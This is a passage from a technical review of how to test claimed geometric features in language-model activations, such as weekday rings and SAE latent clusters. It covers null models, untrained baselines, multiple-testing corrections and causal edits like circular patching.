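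This calculation assumes that the plane was chosen without using the labels. If a researcher looks at four planes, the chance of finding the days in order in at least one is at most 4/360, or 1.1%. Finding them in order in a circular probe's plane is no evidence against chance, because the probe is fitted to the labels. PCA doesn't use the labels, so the correct order in a PCA plot is good evidence. Engels and colleagues saw the correct order in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Even allowing four planes per model, unrelated categories would appear in the correct order in both models only about once in 8,100 tries.

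The order of items around a ring is weak evidence when there are few items. Four seasons have only three possible circular orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so a random ring would have the correct order a third of the time. A permutation test of the order therefore can't give a p-value below 1/3, no matter how many times the labels are shuffled.

If each month resembles its neighbours in the calendar, as Karkada and colleagues found in word statistics, this smooth similarity is enough for PCA to put the months in order almost every time. PCA does the same when the network has a true circular feature. Finding all twelve months in order therefore multiplies the odds of each explanation against chance by about 20 million, but doesn't change the odds between the two.

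Phase randomization can test whether a ring of months contains anything beyond smooth similarity. The method averages the activations for each month and treats each coordinate as a sequence of twelve values. It then splits each sequence into waves, gives each wave a random phase, and adds the waves back together. This exactly preserves the average similarity between months that are one step apart, two steps apart, and so on. If thousands of coordinates contribute, the similarity between individual pairs of months also stays close to these averages.

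Because the null model has the circle built in, nearly every randomized data set will show a ring of months in calendar order, and the real ring will not stand out. A network that really used a circle would fail this test too, so a plot of twelve averages cannot show whether the network uses one. That requires other evidence, such as points between the months or interventions on the network.

### Untrained networks

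A feature may also come from the text and the architecture alone, without training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the Pythia family of open language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A second language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether marked passages activated it.

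For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared. However, latents in the random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every layer, while the trained network had latents in later layers that fired on a wider range of tokens.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one using similar scores. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in small models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Another group found that SAEs extracted much more from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that many words in language are rare and random weights can preserve this sparse structure, whereas concepts in chess need not be rare. They originally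 called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but changed the title to criticize the scores instead, in line with their conclusion that SAEs may still learn real features that these scores don't detect.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, training could change them, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. For Gemma 2 2B, the second version came close to a fully trained SAE on four standard measures. Its interpretability score, for example, was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE.

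This baseline is only partly random, because training can still change its latents a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, while two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Completely frozen decoders did worse, explaining 58% of the variance, compared with 79% for the version with limited movement and 85% for a trained SAE.

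Frozen decoders would also make a useful null model for grouping latents by direction. Among 73,728 directions drawn uniformly at random in 2,304 dimensions, the most similar pair should have a cosine similarity of about 0.13. No pair would reach the 0.5 that Engels and colleagues required for a link, so clusters at that threshold need some explanation. It is fairer to draw the random directions with the same covariance as the activations, which Korznikov and colleagues also tried, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and this alone makes random latents more similar to each other.

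The vectors a model assigns to individual tokens already contain some structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia 160M. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and still gave about 0.38 after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did only slightly better than the token vectors. By the last layer, the difference between the trained and random networks was far beyond chance, but comparing the trained network with random guessing would have greatly overstated what its layers added.

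In a second experiment, on the language model BERT, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative far more accurately than chance. However, they were not significantly more accurate at any layer than the same probes on randomly initialized copies of BERT.

Months could be especially misleading, because an untrained transformer might arrange them in a ring when given natural text, though the effect may be too weak to see. Even with random weights, attention mixes the vectors of nearby words into each activation. The average activation for each month over many passages would contain a little of the seasonal words around it, and Karkada and colleagues showed that such words are enough to put the months in order. Short templates such as "Two days from Monday is" avoid this problem because the surrounding words are the same for every day.

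### 141 hypotheses about models of genes

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives the most detailed example of how a result can depend on the null model. The paper mainly studies scGPT, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. An AI system based on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 tested 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds. In each round, one part of the system read all the earlier results and proposed two to four new hypotheses, and another wrote and ran the experiments.

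One early hypothesis was that the vectors for genes form loops. The system took up to 350 genes, reduced their vectors to 20 principal components, and added up the lifetimes of the loops that persistent homology found. It compared this total with the totals for 20 data sets in which it had shuffled the vectors' entries. In lung tissue, 11 of the 12 layers had significantly more loop structure than the shuffled data. In immune tissue and a second lung data set, all 12 layers did.

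The system then compared the loops with rewired neighbour graphs. It linked each gene to its nearest neighbours, typically 12, then swapped links at random while keeping the number of links per gene fixed. None of the 24 tests was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops are real but depend on exactly which genes are neighbours.

A simpler explanation may be that total lifetime is a poor statistic to use with this null model. For example, if 350 points on a perfect ring are each linked to their 12 nearest neighbours, and distance is measured by counting links, persistent homology finds one loop with a lifetime of 19. Random rewiring keeps the number of links at 2,100 but leaves few triangles to fill the gaps, so the rewired graph contains about 1,500 loops with a lifetime of 1 each. The perfect ring therefore has a much lower total lifetime than the rewired graph, even though its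 one loop lasts 19 times as long as any loop in that graph. If the study's tests worked this way, we should expect a result of 0 out of 24 whether or not the genes form a ring.

Kendiukhov also reports a p-value of 0.006 for the strongest layer in lung tissue. With twenty shuffles, the lowest p-value possible by counting is 0.048, so this figure presumably comes from a fitted curve or from pooling several sets of shuffles.

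Other hypotheses concerned whether the distance between two genes predicts whether one regulates the other. Distances measured along the curved shape of the data predicted this better than straight-line distances, by 0.017 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Genes that are active in the same cells tend to have similar vectors, whether or not one regulates the other. When the null model preserved this tendency, the advantage shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three data sets. At least 15 hypotheses had large effects that disappeared under strict controls.

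About 27 hypotheses passed their main null model. For the strictest audit, the system took the 95th percentile of each null model and required a result to beat the highest of these values. The result therefore had to beat every null model separately, as it should before anyone claims that none of them explains it. Fewer than 15 hypotheses survived. In the audit, the signal beat the threshold by 0.012 in immune tissue, but missed it by 0.008 in lung tissue and by 0.023 in the second lung data set.

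That last figure is the most worrying, because the second lung data set was the only one held back from tuning. Nearly every hypothesis after the 70th built on the same earlier success, so the search had many chances to overfit the other data. The strict audit does not correct for this, because it takes the maximum over null models, not over hypotheses. Kendiukhov describes no correction for testing 141 hypotheses.

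### The search as a source of error

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently active regions in its brain. They had tested many small volumes without correcting for the number of tests. *Go Figure* (2025) argues that people often wrongly cite the study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable, when its point was just that researchers should make this correction.

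Searches for multidimensional features test many candidates, so they can produce false positives by chance. If we test 1,000 clusters that contain no real feature, each with a 1% chance of a false positive, we expect 10 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is $1-0.99^{1000}$, or 99.996%. Testing four planes per cluster, with 1,000 clusters in each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, would require 48,000 tests and produce about 480 false positives at the same rate.

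Inspecting plots by eye has an unknown error rate. One could estimate it by hiding each real plot among 19 plots of null data and asking someone who hasn't seen the real plot to pick the odd one out. A random guess would be right 5% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive among 1,000 clusters below 5%, each cluster needs a p-value of at most 0.00005. That takes 19,999 shuffles per cluster, by the formula for the smallest p-value. Engels and colleagues took about a minute to compute the mixture index for each cloud, so 1,000 clusters would need about 38 years of processor time.

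A maximum-statistic threshold is much cheaper.

1. Shuffle the data and compute the score of every cluster.
2. Keep only the highest score.
3. Repeat this $S$ times.
4. Accept a real cluster if its score is higher than 95% of these maxima.

Nineteen shuffles are enough to test at the 5% level and reduce the running time to about 13 days, although more shuffles would give a more stable threshold. The clusters' scores also have to be comparable, which requires samples of equal size. Otherwise, small clusters with inflated separability indices would supply most of the maxima and set a threshold that large clusters could hardly reach.

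Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, apply the same idea to single coordinates. For each of about 175 concepts, they look for the coordinate whose sign best separates 50 words for the concept from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means no separation. For one coordinate chosen in advance, 5% of random word sets would score above about 0.57. But the search picks the best of Mistral 7B's 4,096 coordinates, which will score higher by chance. Nalagatla and colleagues ran the same search on 100 random sets of 50 words and found that the top 5% scored above 0.651, almost exactly what 4,096 independent coordinates with signs set by coin flips would give. The real concepts averaged 0.854, well above that threshold.

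A search that will be followed by further tests can tolerate some false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are false. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q ,$$

and accept the first $k$. With 1,000 clusters and $q=10\%$, accepting 20 clusters requires the 20th p-value to be at most 0.002, and on average no more than about two of the 20 would be false. If only three clusters stand out, their p-values must be at most 0.0003, which takes at least 3,333 shuffles. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but overlapping clusters may not meet either condition.

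Fitting a distribution to the null scores can reduce the number of shuffles needed. Geirnaert and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to transformed null correlations, and their 5% threshold usually had a true error rate between 4.5% and 5.5%. A search through 1,000 clusters depends on values much farther into the tail, where a slight misfit could change a p-value by a large factor.

Another solution is to hold out half of the text. One can search the other half, choose ten candidates, and fix each candidate's plane and prediction before looking at the held-out half. One then has to correct for only ten tests, so 199 shuffles per candidate are enough. *Spokes, not a Ring* does part of this by finding the weekday plane from some of its excerpts and projecting the others onto it, so the ring in the second group cannot be an accident of fitting the plane.

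Testing on new text does not rule out that a shape is an accident of the particular network or SAE. Ruling that out requires finding the same shape in another model. Engels and colleagues did this for the days of the week and the months, finding rings in both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. But the two models learned from similar kinds of text, so a ring that comes from word statistics would appear in both.

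### Which published claims have controls

Engels and colleagues support the weekday ring in GPT-2 small by comparing its two indices with those of typical clusters. This works as an informal null model because every cluster comes from the same SAE and is analyzed the same way. However, the comparison cannot identify the ring on its own. The weekdays ranked 9th out of 1,000, so if the other clusters are the null data, the p-value is 0.009, and we would expect about nine clusters to do as well by chance. The calendar order of the days is much better evidence than the two indices.

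The table compares the controls behind several claims about language models.

| Claim | Comparison | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday ring (Engels and colleagues) | Typical clusters | Smooth similarity |
| Simplices in Gemma 2 (Levinson) | Random groups of latents | Several unrelated features in one group |
| Shapes for dates and seasons (Tiblias and colleagues) | Shuffled labels | Another order or shape |
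| Separate subspaces in GPT-2 small (Huang and Hahn) | Random rotation and PCA | Groups that reflect the text used |
| Concepts in single coordinates (Nalagatla and colleagues) | 100 random word sets, using the best coordinate | Structure already in the token vectors |

Only the last comparison has a threshold that accounts for the size of the search. None of the five uses an untrained network or preserves the similarity between neighbouring items. Bhalla and colleagues report no false-positive rate for their search with the Ising model. They could estimate one by independently shuffling when each latent fires and counting the groups that the same procedure still finds. This would show how many groups arise by chance, but it would not rule out families of mutually exclusive categories.

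## Testing whether the model uses the shape

To test whether a model uses a shape, researchers edit an activation partway through a computation, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes as expected from the shape. This test is needed because even a shape that passes every comparison with a null model may have no effect on the output. Word statistics can produce a ring in the activations, for example, but later layers may ignore it or use the same information from other directions.

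### An ordered curve that GPT-2 hardly needed

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences that name the year an event began and break off after the first two digits of the year it ended. A sensible completion is a later year. The model put 81.7 percentage points more probability on later years than on earlier ones.

The researchers then ran PCA on activations for 97 start years. In the layers that compare the years, the points lay in chronological order along a curve, which Engels and colleagues describe as U-shaped. The same order appeared in the attention heads that carry the start year to these layers, but not in an irrelevant head. The curve therefore seemed a good candidate for how the model compares years.

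But removing the dimensions that PCA had found barely changed the model's performance. Erasing everything that a linear probe could read about the start year from the heads' output only lowered the difference to 64.7 points. Hanna and colleagues say that their experiments "struggle to prove this causally", which is more accurate than Engels and colleagues' statement that the curve is not causal. The model may keep a second copy of the year elsewhere, or later layers may recover it non-linearly, so these results show that the curve is largely unnecessary, but not that the model never uses it.

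### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues tested the rings with their 49 weekday prompts and with 144 similar ones that combine twelve starting months with twelve durations.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

Random guessing would get about 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right. GPT-2 has both rings but can't do the task, so a model can have a ring without being able to calculate with it. The two larger models can do the task, but they fail when the same problems are written as plain modular addition.

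For these two models, the researchers tested the ring with a procedure that can be called circular patching.

1. At one layer, fit the circular probe to activations at the starting day's token. The probe combines a matrix $W$, which extracts five principal components, with a matrix $P$, which maps them to the plane of the circle.
2. Take a prompt that starts from, say, Monday, and choose a different day, such as Thursday. Let $c'$ be Thursday's ideal position on the unit circle.
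3. Replace the activation with
$$x^*=\bar x+W^{\top}P^{+}\big(c'-PW\bar x\big),$$
where $\bar x$ is the average activation over all prompts and the pseudoinverse $P^{+}$ converts a position in the plane back into five coordinates. (The formula printed in the paper omits $PW$ before the average, which would make the dimensions inconsistent.)
4. Run the remaining layers. Subtract the logit of the new correct answer from the logit of the original one, where a logit is the score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. A negative result means that the edit worked.

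The edited activation has Thursday's position in the plane and the average value in every other direction. Using the averages removes any other trace of Monday that could interfere with the edit. The edit uses the ideal point for Thursday rather than a real Thursday activation, so if it succeeds, a position in the plane is enough to determine which starting day the later layers use.

The researchers made 294 such edits for days and 1,584 for months. In early layers, the edits worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day or month. They became less effective around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the final token.

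The edits usually worked better than swapping in the top five principal components from a real prompt. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the swap left all other directions unchanged, including any that still encoded the original day. A fairer baseline would also set those directions to their averages.

Engels and colleagues also tested the plane they had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B by clustering SAE latents. They fitted a circle within that plane and compared it with the ordinary circular probe from the same layer. The table gives the average logit difference when they applied each probe at layer 8 and at layer 6.

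| Probe from layer 8 | Applied at layer 8 | Applied at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle fitted to principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Circle in the plane found by clustering | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.58 makes the new answer about 13 times as likely as the original, and −2.01 makes it about 7.5 times as likely. At layer 6, the ordinary probe failed completely, while the clustered plane still gave a ratio of about 10. The ordinary probe was fitted to only 49 prompts and may have picked up directions specific to layer 8. The SAE was trained on over a billion tokens of general text, which could explain why its plane transfers better. This is the best evidence that the search through SAE latents found something the model uses, although it covers only one task in one model.

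### Points off the circle

Engels and colleagues also moved the activation in layer 5 of Mistral 7B to positions that no real day occupies. They tried 21 distances from the centre, from 0 to twice the circle's radius, and 100 angles, and recorded which day got the highest logit. The day depended on the angle, so they concluded that the model treats the circle as a multidimensional representation with the starting day encoded in the angle.

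However, seven separate detectors would give the same result. Suppose later layers contain one linear detector per day, each pointing at that day's position. At distance $r$ and angle $\theta$, the detector for day $k$ has the value

$$r\cos\!\left(\theta-\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

At any distance $r>0$ from the centre, the day with the nearest angle has the largest value, so the plane divides into seven wedges. The sweep is evidence against the model using thresholds to read two perpendicular features separately, because that would divide the plane into rectangles.

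### Noise in the fitted subspace

Tiblias and colleagues disrupted the shape instead of moving a point along it. They fitted a map $W$ from activations to a hypothesized shape, drew random noise $\varepsilon$ in the shape's few dimensions, and added it to the activation $x$:

$$x'=x+W^{+}\varepsilon .$$

They added noise to the subspace in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, at the last token of the date or time, for three tasks that the model did well. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Noise had less effect in later layers than in the first, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens.

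Random subspaces are a weak baseline. The model's activations have 3,072 dimensions, so a random plane contains on average 0.07% of the variance associated with dates, and a random 100-dimensional subspace about 3%. The experiment shows that the model relies on information in the fitted subspace, but it provides little evidence about the shape. Six of the seven shapes fitted the seasons almost equally well, and noise in any of their subspaces might do similar damage. Testing the shape would require comparing edits that preserve it with equally large edits that break it.

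Tiblias and colleagues also found that models with better-fitting shapes tended to answer more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.51. The correlation held only for the three Llama models that performed above chance. A more capable model could also have both clearer representations and better answers without one causing the other.

### Steps between group averages

Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one group's average to another's, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's. The probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly. The same happened for colours and temperatures, in tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code. These edits show that the subspace affects the output.

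A smooth change in probability from one word to another is weaker evidence for a continuous shape than the values that appear along a longer path. If the difference between the two words' logits changes in proportion to the distance moved, their relative probabilities follow a smooth S-curve, even for categories with no continuum between them, such as poodle and beagle. If the shape is continuous, a longer path should also pass through specific values in between.

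*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tested longer paths in layer 28 of the same model, comparing straight lines between averages with a curve fitted through all the averages in order. Probability moved through the intermediate days along the curve, but often jumped between days that were not neighbours along straight lines. For weekdays, the outputs strayed from those of the unedited model by a score of 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along straight lines.

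Part of this contrast follows from the geometry of a ring. On an ideal flat ring, only 29% of a straight line from Monday to Thursday lies in the wedges for Tuesday and Wednesday, and that part is close to the centre, where the days are hard to tell apart. The curve also has a built-in advantage because it is constructed to pass through the average activation for every intermediate day.

The reverse experiment avoids this advantage. The researchers specified a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is better evidence that the curve matters, at least near the end of the network.

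### A definition based on interventions

Edits like these suggest defining a feature by what it does instead of by how its values are distributed. Engels and colleagues give such a definition in an appendix. It starts with a set of prompts and a function $h$ that extracts the relevant part of the output, such as the day with the highest logit. Let $M$ stand for the layers after the edit. A projection $P$ onto $r$ dimensions is a representation space if, for every pair of prompts $i$ and $j$,

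$$h\big(M((I-P)x_i+Px_j)\big)=h\big(M(x_j)\big).$$

In words, transferring only that part of the activation always transfers the result. The space is minimal if no space with fewer dimensions works, and a minimal space with two or more dimensions is a multidimensional representation. A representation space is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and adding the outputs from the two parts gives the same result as running the network on both together:

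$$h\big(M(P_1x_j)+M(P_2x_j)\big)=h\big(M(P_1x_j+P_2x_j)\big).$$

The reducibility condition is strict because each part must control the whole result on its own. Suppose $P$ covers everything that differs between two prompts, and we combine the first part of one prompt's activation with the second part of the other's. The first part would have to produce one prompt's answer and the second part the other's, which is possible only if the answers are the same. A minimal space also cannot be reducible, since each of its parts would be a smaller representation space.

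Under this definition, latitude and longitude are irreducible if the task is to name a city, because both are needed. This holds even if they are statistically independent, which would make them reducible under the statistical definition. If the task is to say whether the city is north of the equator, latitude is enough, so the minimal space has one dimension.

Because the definition depends on the task, it cannot guide a search for unknown features. Someone searching for them doesn't know which prompts to write or which part of the output to compare. Using all text and the complete output would not help, because the only space certain to satisfy the definition is then the entire activation.

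Once researchers have chosen a task, they can train a projection to search for a suitable subspace. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used distributed alignment search, which adjusts the projection until transferring the selected part of the activation changes the answer as intended. In Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-dimensional subspace could transfer the starting month at the final token with over 95% success. The best subspace was usually the largest one tested, so the results don't suggest that a plane would have been enough.

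### What a successful edit leaves open

Circular patching replaces both coordinates of a plane at once, so it would succeed even if the plane held two separate features instead of a ring. For example, if one direction encoded a verb's tense and another its number, replacing both would reliably turn a past singular verb into a present plural one. A more specific test would replace one coordinate at a time. If the features were separate, some choice of axes would let each edit change only one property of the output, whereas with a ring the result would depend on both coordinates together for any choice of axes.

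An edit can also work through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing a subspace can activate a dormant pathway. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Monday and −1 for Thursday, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every real input, but a negative value would make the model give Thursday's answer. Now transfer Thursday's value to a Monday activation along the diagonal $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

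$$(1,0)+u\,\big[u\cdot(-1,0)-u\cdot(1,0)\big]=(0,-1).$$

The model gives Thursday's answer, so the diagonal appears to represent the day. Yet replacing the whole activation with Thursday's, $(-1,0)$, has no effect.

This suggests comparing every subspace edit with a full replacement. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that learned subspace edits can have the larger effect. Keeping edits small doesn't prevent this, because the diagonal edit has length 1.41 and the full replacement has length 2. In early layers, the circular edits of Engels and colleagues had slightly less effect than full replacement. But the comparison measures only the size of an effect, so it can't confirm that the model uses the edited direction. *Whose Effect Is It?* also notes a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful.

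On the weekday ring, real activations rarely fall in the gaps between days. *Spokes, not a Ring* moved activations around the ring in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. *Manifold Steering* reported smooth changes, but in layer 28, where activations translate almost directly into logits. In layer 2, small edits had the least effect along seven spokes running outwards through the days. Earlier work found that ordinary activations tend to lie in such insensitive regions, although Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify ordinary activations.

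They also tested whether the gaps between days on the ring represent times of day, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving a day's position halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large edits along a direction that separates late from early, and lies outside the plane of the ring, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not in the gaps of the ring. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", also shift a day's position about as much as "late" and "early" do.

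Even within the ring's normal range, an edit can show that the model reads the starting day or month from a circle without showing that it calculates by rotating around that circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used probes and edits to show that Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary numbers instead of rotating. At the final token, information about the answer appeared at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25. When they transferred the layer-18 result of a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the sum before conversion to a month, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the adding, and disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.
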